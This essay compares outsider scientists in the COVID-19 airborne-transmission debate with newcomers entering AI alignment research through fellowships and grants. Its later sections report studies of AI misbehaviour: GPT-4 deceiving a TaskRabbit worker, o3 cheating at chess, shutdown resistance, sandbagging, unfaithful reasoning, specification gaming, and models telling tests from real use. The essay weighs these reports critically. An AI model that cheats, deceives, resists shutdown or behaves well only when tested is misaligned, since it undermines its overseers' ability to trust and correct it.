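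These figures show that most exposures in hospital did not lead to infection, but that doesn't mean droplets caused the infections that did occur. Chagla and colleagues also cite studies in which fewer than 20% of people caught the virus from an infected member of their household. People who live together are within range of each other's droplets every day, so a low rate is as hard to explain with the droplet theory as with the aerosol theory. Jimenez and colleagues explain such results by large differences in how much virus patients give off. They add that many modern hospitals are very well ventilated. If so, infection-control specialists were drawing on experience from some of the places where airborne spread was least likely.

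### The appeal of July 2020

The letter from Chagla's group replied to *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (Morawska and Milton, 2020). Lidia Morawska is a physicist in Brisbane who studies air quality, and Donald Milton is a physician at the University of Maryland who studies how people exhale viruses. They addressed their appeal to doctors and health authorities and published it in an infectious disease journal, with the support of 239 scientists.

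Morawska and Milton first argued from physics that a 5 µm particle released at a height of 1.5 m would drift tens of metres on ordinary indoor air currents before it reached the floor. As evidence from outbreaks, they cited a poorly ventilated restaurant in China where diners at other tables had caught the virus from one infected customer, although video recordings showed no contact between them. They also cited laboratory work in which the virus remained infectious in floating particles, and studies that had found other live viruses in exhaled breath or in the air of patients' rooms.

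Morawska and Milton admitted that the evidence for airborne transmission was incomplete, but argued that it was just as incomplete for droplets and surfaces, on which authorities had based their advice. They asked for precautions against every route that might be important, including more outdoor air in public buildings, filters and germicidal ultraviolet lamps, and less crowding. Some of these measures, such as opening windows, cost little.

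Morawska and Milton's request was modest. They still wanted people to wash their hands and keep their distance, and they did not say that most spread was airborne. Readers could also check their point about incomplete evidence without knowing any physics. WHO nevertheless responded that the evidence was unconvincing, according to *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation*, a study of Canadian news coverage.

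### Where the 5-micrometre rule came from

In still air, a 5 µm particle takes about half an hour to fall 1.5 m, which is long enough to drift across a room. The falling speed of a small particle rises roughly with the square of its diameter, so a 100 µm particle, which is 20 times as wide, falls about 400 times as fast and lands in about five seconds. The boundary between particles that drift and particles that fall straight to the ground is therefore near 100 µm. The guidance put it at 5 µm and so misclassified a very large range of particles, the largest of which hold 8,000 times as much liquid as the smallest.

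*How did we get here* (Randall, Ewing and colleagues, 2021) looked for the source of the mistake. Katherine Randall was in Virginia Tech's English department, and Thomas Ewing was a historian there. They worked with the chemist Jose-Luis Jimenez, Marr and Lydia Bourouiba, who studies fluid dynamics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team followed citations backwards from WHO and CDC guidance and compared what each older source meant by "airborne" with how later authors used it.

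When publications cited a source for the 5 µm line, the citations often led back to William Wells, a Harvard engineer who studied airborne infection in the 1930s with his wife Mildred, a physician. But Wells's 1934 papers don't mention 5 µm. He put the boundary at about 100 µm, based on whether a particle would hit the ground before it dried out.

The smaller number came from studies of industrial dust in the 1930s and 1940s, which suggested that only particles of about 1 to 5 µm reach the deepest parts of the lungs. The tuberculosis bacterium has to get there to cause an infection. In 1962 Wells's collaborators published proof that tuberculosis is airborne. They had piped air from a tuberculosis ward to 150 guinea pigs for two years, and about three a month became infected. No animals became infected in a second group, whose air had passed under ultraviolet light.

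Tuberculosis was the first important disease that modern specialists accepted as airborne. Randall and colleagues think that around this time the specialists confused the size of particle that reaches the deep lung with the size that stays in the air. The specialists then applied the same number to other diseases, including ones that can start outside the deep lung. The coronavirus can infect cells in the nose, so any particle small enough to inhale could start an infection.

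Randall and colleagues found no document in which anyone explicitly swapped one meaning for the other, so this last step is an inference. The error in the number is much more certain. *SARS-CoV-2 indoor air transmission is a threat that can be addressed with science* (Samet, Burke and colleagues, 2021), by a group that included public health researchers as well as aerosol scientists, also proposed 100 µm as the dividing line.

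Marr and Jimenez could tell that the number was physically impossible, but finding out how it had got into the guidance required reading decades of old papers and checking what they had originally meant. Apparently few of the specialists who repeated the number had done so.

### The older mistake about distance

A second mistake was to treat infection at close range as evidence of droplets. It probably influenced WHO more, because WHO's case rested mainly on such infections. Jimenez and colleagues trace it to Charles Chapin, the health officer of Providence, Rhode Island, who argued in 1910 that people caught most contagious diseases through contact with the sick. Before the discovery of germs, doctors had blamed many diseases on bad air, and Chapin complained that he could not teach people to avoid contact while they still believed this. He concluded that droplets were the likely cause when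 people fell ill after being near a patient.

Aerosols, like cigarette smoke, are most concentrated close to the person who breathes them out, so the droplet and aerosol theories both predict infection at close range. Alexander Langmuir, who later ran epidemiology at the CDC, missed this when illness fell after the US military reduced crowding in barracks. He counted the fall as evidence for droplets, but more space between soldiers would also have diluted the air they shared.

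The rule about keeping 1–2 m apart has a separate history, but it also depends partly on a misreading. In the 1890s the German bacteriologist Carl Flügge and his team showed that people expel bacteria when they talk and cough. They used the word "droplets" for particles of every size, and waited up to five hours for the smallest to settle on their plates. Later writers remembered only the large ones that fell nearby. In another early experiment, a researcher gargled with harmless bacteria and recited Shakespeare in the empty chamber of the House of Commons in London, and colonies grew on plates more than 21 m away.

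Specialists were slow to correct these beliefs. They regarded measles and chickenpox as droplet diseases until the 1980s, when they could no longer explain away outbreaks among people who had never been in the same room as the patient. This record should have made them less confident in March 2020.

Jimenez and colleagues compare the episode with the rejection of John Snow, who traced cholera to water, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. These comparisons are of limited use because people forget the many rejected outsiders who were wrong.

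### How the official wording changed

Evidence for airborne spread grew stronger over the next two years. The clearest evidence came from places where infected people had never met. In *Airborne Transmission of SARS-CoV-2 Delta Variant within Tightly Monitored Isolation Facility*, Fox-Lewis, Williamson and colleagues (2022) describe a traveller in New Zealand who was isolating across a corridor from a family-sized group, in a room more than 2 m away. Three of the group later tested positive. Their viral sequences matched the traveller's and differed from that of the one group member who had arrived infected.

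*A Sanitation Argument for Clean Indoor Air* summarises other findings that the virus spread far more easily indoors than outdoors, and that 33–59% of transmission came from people who had no symptoms at the time and so were not coughing or sneezing. The second finding is less decisive evidence of airborne transmission, since talking also produces droplets.

WHO and the CDC changed their wording in small steps, most of which Jimenez and colleagues record:

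| Date | Organisation | Position |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | WHO | The virus is not airborne, except during certain medical procedures |
| July 2020 | WHO | Airborne spread is possible but unlikely |
| September 2020 | CDC | Accepts airborne spread on its website, then deletes the text three days later |
| November 2020 | WHO | Promotes ventilation without explaining the change |
| April 2021 | WHO | Aerosols are important, but the word "airborne" does not appear |
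| May 2021 | CDC | Inhaling aerosols is important |
| December 2021 | WHO | One web page states that airborne spread matters at short and long range |
| April 2024 | WHO | Proposes new terms for all diseases that spread through the air |

WHO was advising people to ventilate rooms by November 2020, before it admitted that aerosols mattered. Ventilation does nothing against droplets that fall within seconds, so in practice WHO had already accepted part of the outsiders' argument.

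WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology for pathogens that transmit through the air* (2024) uses "through the air" for spread by particles that people inhale and by particles that land directly on the mouth, nose or eyes. It calls all of them "infectious respiratory particles" and drops the 5 µm cutoff without setting a new one. WHO does not appear to have revised these terms since.

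According to the report's summary, scientists in different disciplines had used words such as "airborne" in different ways, which may have caused confusion. This is true but understates the disagreement. In 2020 the two sides also gave different practical advice on respirators and ventilation, which a shared vocabulary would not have resolved. *Global health groups propose new terminology for pathogens that spread through the air*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, notes that WHO and the CDC were reluctant to use the word "airborne" until well into the pandemic.

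### How much spread is airborne

Few people now deny that the virus can spread through the air, but nobody has measured what share of infections happen that way. *Mechanistic transmission modeling of COVID-19 on the Diamond Princess* (Azimi, Keshavarz and colleagues, 2021) estimated that more than half of infections were airborne on a cruise ship with a large outbreak early in 2020. The estimate comes from a model, so it depends on assumptions about how much virus people gave off and how they mixed. It also includes particles inhaled at close range. Cases like the one in New Zealand prove that the virus can cross a corridor but don't show how often it does.

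Chagla and colleagues granted that aerosols might spread the virus in crowded, badly ventilated rooms, but insisted that the main route was "short range through droplets and close contact". They may well be right about short range, but most infections could happen within 2 m even if nearly all of them came from inhaled particles. Jimenez and colleagues reply that if particles can infect people across a room, where they are diluted, they must do so more easily close up. This argument is strong, and it means that a nurse at the bedside needs a respirator even if the virus never crosses the ward.

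Most of the published dissent by specialists dates from 2020, before much of this evidence existed, so it may not represent what they think now. Randall and colleagues wrote in October 2021 that some leading health officials still rejected or misunderstood airborne spread. Other doctors had changed their minds by then, and *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* reports that leading medical journals were publishing articles in favour of airborne transmission by the spring of 2021.

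### The paper by Zhang, Molina and colleagues

Outsiders who were right about aerosols could still make bad mistakes. In June 2020 the atmospheric chemists Renyi Zhang and Mario Molina, with three colleagues, published *Identifying airborne transmission as the dominant route for the spread of COVID-19* in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. Molina had shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on the ozone layer. The paper concluded that the virus spread mainly through the air and that rules on face coverings had determined the course of the pandemic worldwide.

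As evidence, the team compared case counts before and after authorities required masks, in northern Italy on 6 April and in New York City on 17 April. It fitted straight lines to the counts and attributed the change in slope to the masks. But governments and the public had changed many other things in the same weeks. The team wrongly treated the mask rule as the only difference in regulation between New York City and the rest of the country. Infections also take a week or more to appear in case counts, so the slope just after a new rule mostly reflects what people did before it.

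Masks block droplets as well as aerosols, so even a perfect estimate of their effect would not have shown how the virus travelled. In *Identifying airborne transmission as the dominant route for the spread of COVID-19*, Zhang and Molina's team argued that distancing and quarantine had already closed off the other routes. But many people were not in quarantine, and people in quarantine often lived with someone who was infected. Researchers at Johns Hopkins reviewed the study, found that it provided no information on which route was dominant, and advised the journal to consider retracting it.

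A week after publication, 44 scientists, many of them epidemiologists, asked *PNAS* to retract the paper. One of them explained his decision to sign in Retraction Watch's *I agree with your conclusions completely and your paper is still terrible* (2020). Noah Haber, who helped organise the request, told BuzzFeed News he worried that people would take the paper as rigorous science and act on it. The signatories feared that readers would feel safe in crowds as long as they wore a mask.

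Molina called the criticisms minor and said that those demanding a retraction "just didn't understand our paper", according to a press report preserved by News Sniffer, a website that records changes to news articles. In the same report, Marr, a former postdoctoral researcher under Molina, said other studies showed that masks helped but this one added nothing to them. *PNAS* said it was looking into the concerns and does not appear to have retracted the paper.

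The paper had also avoided normal peer review. Molina was a member of the Academy, and *PNAS* let members choose the reviewers for some of their papers. Mandavilli (2020), in *Another one bites the dust*, quotes Ivan Oransky, a founder of Retraction Watch, as saying that authors who pick their reviewers will not get the rigour that science needs. If an unknown chemist had submitted the same manuscript, an epidemiologist would probably have reviewed it before publication.

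Zhang and Molina were experts on airborne particles, but their paper was about why case counts had changed in Italy and New York. That is a question for epidemiologists and statisticians, who know how many other explanations to rule out. Like Walach's paper on vaccine deaths, theirs failed because of a misjudgment about what the data could show.

### Outsiders to the profession or to the question

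Marr and several of her allies had worked on airborne infection for years. She became interested when her son kept catching colds at daycare despite its cleaning rules, according to Virginia Tech Magazine. By 2020 she had studied how viruses travel through the air for more than a decade. She told NPR that journals had rejected her papers because the work did not belong to any established discipline.

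Others had also done relevant work before the pandemic. In 2009 Morawska measured the particles people breathe out. Yuguo Li, a mechanical engineer in Hong Kong, helped show in 2004 that SARS probably spread through the air of a housing estate. A year before the pandemic, he and three specialists in medicine and public health published a commentary, *Recognition of aerosol transmission of infectious agents* (Tellier, Li and colleagues, 2019).

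Some of the group were not really outsiders. Milton has degrees in medicine and public health, and Morawska's laboratory was a WHO collaborating centre, as CIDRAP's *Global experts* notes. Benjamin Cowling, an infectious disease epidemiologist, was among the 239 supporters. Jimenez's background was further from the field. He told the Simons Foundation's *Put a Mask On It* (2021) that he had been working on pollution, climate change and indoor air when he read about a choir in Washington State whose members had fallen ill after a rehearsal. He contacted the choir and studied the outbreak with Marr and others, so he too worked with people who already knew the subject.

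According to *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health*, most members of WHO's expert group on infection prevention were clinicians with a background in hospital infections, and they made little use of evidence about how the virus physically moves. Randall and colleagues point out that WHO's infection-control committee included several experts on handwashing but none on airborne transmission. By Ballantyne's definition, these advisers were trespassing when they judged how far a particle could float, because the question was outside their expertise, even though they held the official positions.

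How a respiratory virus spreads is what Ballantyne calls a hybridized question. Physicists can calculate how long a particle floats, but they need virologists to find out whether it is still infectious and epidemiologists to find out who falls ill. Marr seems to have understood this. She told NPR that doctors and health officials are experts in what the virus does in the body and in controlling it across a population, and that her field could add the mechanics of transmission. Her conduct fits Levy and Varley's advice to know when to defer, which does not mean deferring to a profession on every question it has answered.

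The distinction also affects how to read the statistics on outsiders. Marr's COVID-19 papers probably cite many of the same journals as her earlier ones, so Hill and colleagues would count them as a small pivot. Her success therefore doesn't contradict their finding that scientists far from their earlier work rarely write top papers. Sikdar and colleagues' rule could classify her as an insider or an outsider, depending on whether her work on airborne influenza counted as infectious disease research. Neither measure would show that in March 2020 she knew more about how particles carry viruses than most of the people advising WHO.

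## What the COVID-19 evidence implies for mass entry into alignment research

People from other fields have also begun to enter alignment research, though in the thousands rather than the hundreds of thousands. The COVID-19 evidence is an uncertain guide to how good their work will be, because the two fields differ in how much is already known, how quickly mistakes are found and how long newcomers stay.

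### The size of the field

In 2025 about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety, which includes alignment research and work on preventing the misuse of AI systems. Another 500 or so worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical matters. The number of technical workers was up from about 300 in 2022 and has grown by roughly 21% a year since 2010. These estimates count the staff of organisations that focus on AI safety, so they leave out many university researchers and several Chinese groups that do similar work. They also include some people who work mostly on something else, but the real number of technical researchers is probably well above 600.

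The number of papers has grown much faster. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by subject, based on their titles and abstracts. Papers on safety, again including misuse, made up 0.5% of the total in 2020 and 6.4% in 2025. Their number rose from about 35 to nearly 1,300, roughly doubling every year, while the staff of safety organisations took three years to double. Much of the growth therefore probably came from people who work outside those organisations, although some researchers may have begun to describe the same kind of work as safety research.

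Silva found 2,182 safety papers from a six-year period, over half from 2025. Most of them are too recent for other researchers to have tested thoroughly.

### Ways into the field

Many newcomers enter through short research fellowships. The best documented is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which pairs fellows with experienced researchers for about three months. MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 program and that it made about 120 offers. Fellows can then apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding, and according to MATS's *Summer 2026*, roughly 80% of those who applied in recent cohorts got it.

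Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, runs a similar fellowship. Together, such programmes will probably turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, several times the number who worked at technical safety organisations a year earlier, though some people complete more than one fellowship and others leave the field afterwards. In COVID-19 research, newcomers outnumbered outbreak scientists by even more, about twelve to one by Sikdar and colleagues' count.

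The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has tried to attract academics from other disciplines. *The Alignment Project* reports that the institute and its partners awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports over 800 applications from 466 institutions, with winners from fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. Griffin expected a second round in the summer of 2026, but the institute now thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year.

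### How researchers check alignment work

Many alignment papers never go through peer review. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) examined research on "scheming", in which AI systems covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. As far as they could tell, none of the main studies presented as evidence of scheming had passed formal peer review. Much of the work appeared in blog posts or on social media, sometimes with a warning that it was preliminary, but other people then cited it as if it were firm.

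Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for outside checks in ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their own limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its main claim. The sample is tiny, and Navaie, who wants the field to adopt a code of research standards, graded the papers alone. The test is also harsh, because a new paper can't cite a replication nobody has attempted yet. Looking for replications published afterwards would be fairer.

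### Entrants compared with established researchers

No published study appears to compare entrants' alignment research with that of established researchers. The closest data come from MATS, whose mentors rate their fellows on a scale of roughly 1 to 10, but only relative to other fellows.

MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* bears loosely on outsiders. In a recent cohort, nine fellows had a referee from what MATS calls "other STEM" academia, presumably scientific fields other than computer science. Their mentor evaluations averaged 7.90, compared with 7.38 for the other 77 fellows.

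Nine people are too few to show that outsiders do better, and a fellow with a physicist as a referee may have worked on machine learning for years. All 86 fellows had also passed a very selective process, and if reviewers are harder on applicants from distant fields, the few who get in will be unusually good. The ratings are also only a rough measure of research quality, because they include fellows' knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims, and mentors who liked a fellow tended to give high marks for everything.

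### What an entrant might not know

Some of the worst outsider papers on COVID-19 failed because their authors didn't know something that specialists could have told them, such as what a register of suspected side effects records. Newcomers to alignment research have fewer settled facts to miss. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* gave applicants a choice of two very broad problems: how to prevent AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they attempt to, and how to design systems that do not attempt to. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, says in a statement published by the institute that "there is still large amounts of research to be done" just to make such goals concrete.

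Experience helps less where methods are unsettled, as Bao and colleagues found for the period when deep learning overtook older techniques. This is a good reason to expect a smaller pivot penalty in alignment research than in COVID-19 research, but nobody has measured the penalty in alignment research.

Entrants can still repeat old mistakes. Researchers have often trained a model to score well on some measure and found that it did so in a way they didn't want, a problem known as specification gaming. Summerfield and colleagues cite a large literature on it. Newcomers who have not read that literature may mistake a high score for a solution, as the builders of many COVID-19 imaging models did. They may also assume that the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer fully explains how it reached that answer. In experiments, models have changed their answers because of a hint without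 mentioning the hint in their written reasoning.

### How far entrants have to move

Silva notes that most peer-reviewed technical safety work appears at machine-learning and language-processing conferences, so a machine-learning researcher who already publishes there would cite many of the same sources after moving into alignment. That is a small pivot by Hill and colleagues' measure. The larger adjustment may be to the standard of success, because a method that works 99.9% of the time is excellent in most of machine learning, but the remaining 0.1% may be what matters in safety research.

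Mathematicians have more to learn. A proof about an idealised AI system can be correct but have no bearing on real systems, which may not meet its assumptions. Physicists who built epidemic models had the same problem. Mathematicians need colleagues who train and test AI models and can tell them which assumptions are realistic.

Psychologists know how to design an experiment with a control group and how readily people see intentions in animals and machines. Their training covers much less about how a language model's instructions and training shape its output. A model's answers to a standard questionnaire may also mean little if its training data included the questionnaire and the usual answers.

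When MATS grades applicants, it multiplies their score for research skills by 1.0 if their experience matches the research they want to do, by 0.85 if it is adjacent and by 0.60 if it is distant. For applicants to its experimental projects, research skills count for half of the total. If an applicant scores 80 out of 100 for research skills, distant experience cuts that to 48 and lowers the total by 16 points. The 40% discount looks a little like the pivot penalty, but it is a judgement about applicants and isn't based on measurements of their later work. In *A3 — Are the composite weights right?*, MATS asks whether these values are correct.

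Entrants may also miss relevant knowledge because research on AI ethics, which deals with harms such as discrimination, has its own experts and conferences. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers and found that safety and ethics researchers mostly work separately. In Silva's sample, 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Silva argues that safety researchers have defined their subject in a way that excludes racism. Even if that argument is only partly right, a sociologist who joins a safety team may find nobody there who knows the existing research on how AI systems harm people. WHO's advisers on infection control similarly lacked knowledge of airborne transmission.

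### Whether anyone can score the results

People who forecast COVID-19 deaths found out within weeks whether they were right. Much alignment research concerns systems that do not exist yet, and researchers are trying to prevent the outcome that worries them most. They therefore cannot build a track record like those in the Forecast Hub for the most important claims.

Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated measurements, but the researchers usually choose the tests themselves. The COVID-19 imaging models also scored very well until someone tried them on images from another hospital. The equivalent check in alignment research would be to test a method on AI models and situations that its inventors had not used.

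Even that check has a weakness that X-rays do not. Language models can distinguish transcripts of safety tests from transcripts of ordinary use better than chance, so a model could behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. Summerfield and colleagues object that sorting transcripts is different from recognising that one is being tested. They are right about what the experiment showed, but anyone relying on a test result still needs evidence that the model would behave the same way outside the test.

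Some narrower questions can be scored fairly. For example, one team can try to break another team's safeguard, or plant a fault in a model and see whether others can find it. Contests like these would let an unknown entrant prove their ability without credentials, as Youyang Gu did with his forecasts.

### How long entrants stay and who teaches them

Most outsiders wrote one or two papers on COVID-19 and went back to their own subjects. Entrants to alignment research seem much more likely to stay. MATS says that about 80% of its former fellows work in AI safety or security. This is probably too high, because it comes from a voluntary survey that MATS warns successful alumni are more likely to answer. But many fellows clearly continue with research. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that 146 of 199 people from cohorts 5.0 to 7.1 had published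 at least one paper after the programme.

People who stay in a new field have time to learn from their first mistakes. In Xiang and colleagues' study, doctoral students who had changed field kept pace with those who had not. Someone who spends a year in alignment research after a fellowship is more like those students than like an engineer who wrote a single COVID-19 paper in April 2020.

Some former fellows use their training for AI capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. In 2024, three alumni told MATS that they were doing this kind of work, although one described the job as partly alignment. This risk had no real counterpart in COVID-19 research, because scientists from other fields who left the subject did not go on to make the virus more infectious.

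Supervision is the other big advantage over 2020. MATS has about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows, so each fellow can get a good deal of attention. The UK AI Security Institute can also give the researchers it funds an expert to discuss ideas with. But neither could easily extend this support to everyone who wants it. In 2026, MATS had about 18 applicants for every person it offered a place. Experienced researchers who can supervise beginners are already scarce, and any who took on several more fellows would have less time for each fellow and for their own research.

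### A criticism from animal psychology

Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist, and his eleven co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute used the history of research on apes to criticise studies of scheming. In the 1970s several teams believed they had taught apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". The researchers collected impressive examples like this but did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance.

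The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that his chimpanzee, Nim, could use language. He recorded every exchange, counted the signs, and discovered that trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's longer "sentences" was a string of 16 signs begging for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on scheming. According to one widely repeated story, GPT-4, an OpenAI model, deceived a worker hired through the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. But a researcher had suggested the website and operated it for the model. To test whether models would hide dangerous knowledge, researchers in another study told them to give wrong answers and compared the results with those of models told to answer correctly. The models gave more wrong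 answers when told to, which shows that they can follow such an instruction, but not that they would hide knowledge without one.

Summerfield and colleagues also argue that a menacing story can make an ordinary result look sinister. In some experiments, researchers tell a model to complete a task no matter what and then tell it to shut down. If the model sometimes carries on, the researchers report that it resisted shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues compare this with telling a model to recommend one dessert while saying that another is better. The model might waver in the same way, but nobody would call that a threat to humanity.

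Summerfield and colleagues accept some of the evidence for scheming, and they do not claim that it is impossible or even unlikely. They agree that OpenAI's o3 cheated when it tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of its games against a strong chess program. But they object that the researchers who ran the games also counted unexpected moves as possible cheating, since those might just have been bad moves.

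Summerfield and colleagues spend much of the article answering objections they expect from alignment researchers. One is that even a single worrying example matters if the worst case is a catastrophe. They reply that without repeating the experiment, nobody can tell a tendency from a fluke. This reply is only partly convincing, because if a model can reliably deceive its developers in one situation, a safeguard that depends on its honesty is already unsafe, even if such situations are rare. Another objection is that AI improves so quickly that careful studies may be out of date before they appear. Summerfield and colleagues concede that AI differs from chimpanzees in this respect, and that releasing results early is sometimes right, but they think "the scales have been tipped excessively towards speed".

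Their article is a good example of knowledge from another discipline being useful in alignment research. But they already worked at an institute that studies AI models, so like Linsey Marr they were hardly new to the question. They mostly criticise papers by people they describe as part of a "tight-knit community", and they warn of groupthink. Their criticism therefore doesn't justify keeping outsiders away, and if anything is a reason to recruit people who know how to run controlled experiments.

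### What a false assurance would cost

A bad alignment paper could do the most harm by persuading a developer that a dangerous system is safe. Navaie argues that alignment researchers have to show that a system won't behave dangerously, which takes far stronger evidence than showing that it can do something, and writes that "even a 0.1% risk of failure could hide an existential catastrophe". If a system behaves dangerously once in every 1,000 uses, a test of 100 uses will miss the problem about nine times out of ten.

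False assurances did harm during the pandemic too, but doctors could stop prescribing hydroxychloroquine once large trials had found no benefit. Developers who were wrongly assured that an AI system was safe might not get the chance to correct the error if the system were capable enough to escape their control. The case for special caution depends heavily on how likely that is, which remains disputed.

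Few alignment papers certify that anything is safe. An untested idea that turns out to be wrong mostly wastes the time of its author and readers. The danger comes from mistakes in the much smaller number of results that companies or governments rely on when deciding whether to release a system. Strict independent checks on those results would not stop newcomers from exploring new ideas.

### The arguments for and against mass entry

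Supporters of mass entry argue that the field has too few people for the size of the problem. MATS believes that "ambitious people from a wide range of backgrounds and career stages can meaningfully contribute". In the UK government's announcement of the Alignment Project, one supporter hopes to "bring more ideas to bear on the problem". If nobody knows which approach will work, more independent attempts raise the chance that one succeeds.

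That argument requires entrants to try different things. Madhukar Pai feared in 2020 that many newcomers to COVID-19 research would pursue the same ideas. Fellowships could have the same effect in alignment research, because MATS groups its fellows around their mentors' existing research agendas. This probably protects fellows from basic mistakes, but doubling their number would not double the number of new approaches. Grants to established researchers in other disciplines seem better suited to producing new approaches, though they offer less protection against errors.

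Most people who urge caution are concerned about standards and don't want to shut anyone out. Summerfield and colleagues write that work that isn't credible has "negative knock-on effects for the entire field", because policymakers and other scientists may stop listening. Navaie wants researchers to treat every claim of safety as false until it has survived serious attempts to disprove it. Such attempts take experienced people's time, and a large influx of newcomers would increase the demand for that time long before many of them became experienced.

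### An illustrative sum

Mass entry could improve a field while making its average paper worse. Suppose specialists write 100 papers, 10 of them strong, and outsiders then write 1,000 more that are strong 61% less often. Hill and colleagues found that gap between COVID-19 papers with the largest and smallest pivots. The outsiders' success rate would be 3.9% (10% × 0.39), so they would produce 39 strong papers. The field would then have 49 strong papers instead of 10, but their share would have fallen from 10% to about 4.5%.

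Only the 61% comes from data, and it may not fit alignment research. It reflects which journals published the papers, not how many were sound, and applying it to every entrant assumes they all come from very distant fields. If newcomers produced strong papers only 30% less often, they would add 70 strong papers, and the share would be about 7.3%. The calculation also assumes that later arrivals are as able as earlier ones and that no two strong papers make the same discovery.

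It also assumes that specialists write as many good papers as before while supervising and reviewing newcomers. But even if they stopped writing altogether, the field would still have 39 strong papers, almost four times as many as it started with.

The weak papers are a bigger problem, as they rise from 90 to 1,051. If one weak paper in 100 gave a false assurance that a developer acted on, there would be about ten such papers instead of one. Whether 39 more strong papers are worth that depends on how much damage a false assurance does, which this calculation does not include.

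### Finding the strong papers

A strong paper is of little use if nobody notices it. Suppose the people who need the results have time to read 100 papers closely, and a close reading always reveals whether a paper is strong. If only the specialists' 100 papers exist, readers find all ten strong ones. If outsiders add 1,000 papers and readers choose 100 of the 1,100 at random, they find four or five. They could ignore the outsiders' papers and find ten again, but then they would gain nothing from the influx.

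A quick check could help them choose. Say that it passes 80% of strong papers and 20% of weak ones. The table shows how many strong papers the readers would find if they spent the same total time as before:

| Papers available | How readers choose | Strong papers found |
|---|---|---|
| 100 by specialists | Read them all | 10 |
| 1,100 by everyone | Pick at random | 4 or 5 |
| 1,100 by everyone | Quick check that takes a fifth as long as a close reading | 8 |
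| 1,100 by everyone | Quick check that takes a tenth as long | 11 |
| 1,100 by everyone | Quick check that takes no time | 16 |

If a check takes a tenth as long as a close reading, readers could check about 306 papers and closely read the 69 that pass. The field would have 39 more strong papers than before, but its readers would find only one more. A more accurate check or more readers would improve this result. With time for 1,100 close readings, they would find all 49 strong papers.

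An influx does bring more potential reviewers. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) found that nearly all of the long-run growth in computer science papers came from a growing number of authors, who could in principle review one another's work. But most of the new reviewers would be newcomers themselves, and Ioannidis's team feared the same in COVID-19 research.

Programmes can also select people before they write anything, and MATS's records suggest how well that works. MATS uses language models to grade applications against written criteria. Mentors hardly ever chose final-stage applicants with the lowest grades, so the grading seems good enough to screen out applicants whom mentors would reject anyway. Predicting who will do well is much harder. According to MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, information from the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of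 the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts. Applicants who did well on a coding test were more likely to get in, but their scores had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings.

These figures would look better if MATS could also have rated the people it turned away, since differences among good applicants are the hardest to predict. Still, an organiser at MATS thought it plausible in 2023 that between one and five fellows accounted for most of the programme's impact. If nobody can identify those few in advance, admitting more people is a sensible way to avoid missing them, as long as there are enough mentors for everyone admitted.
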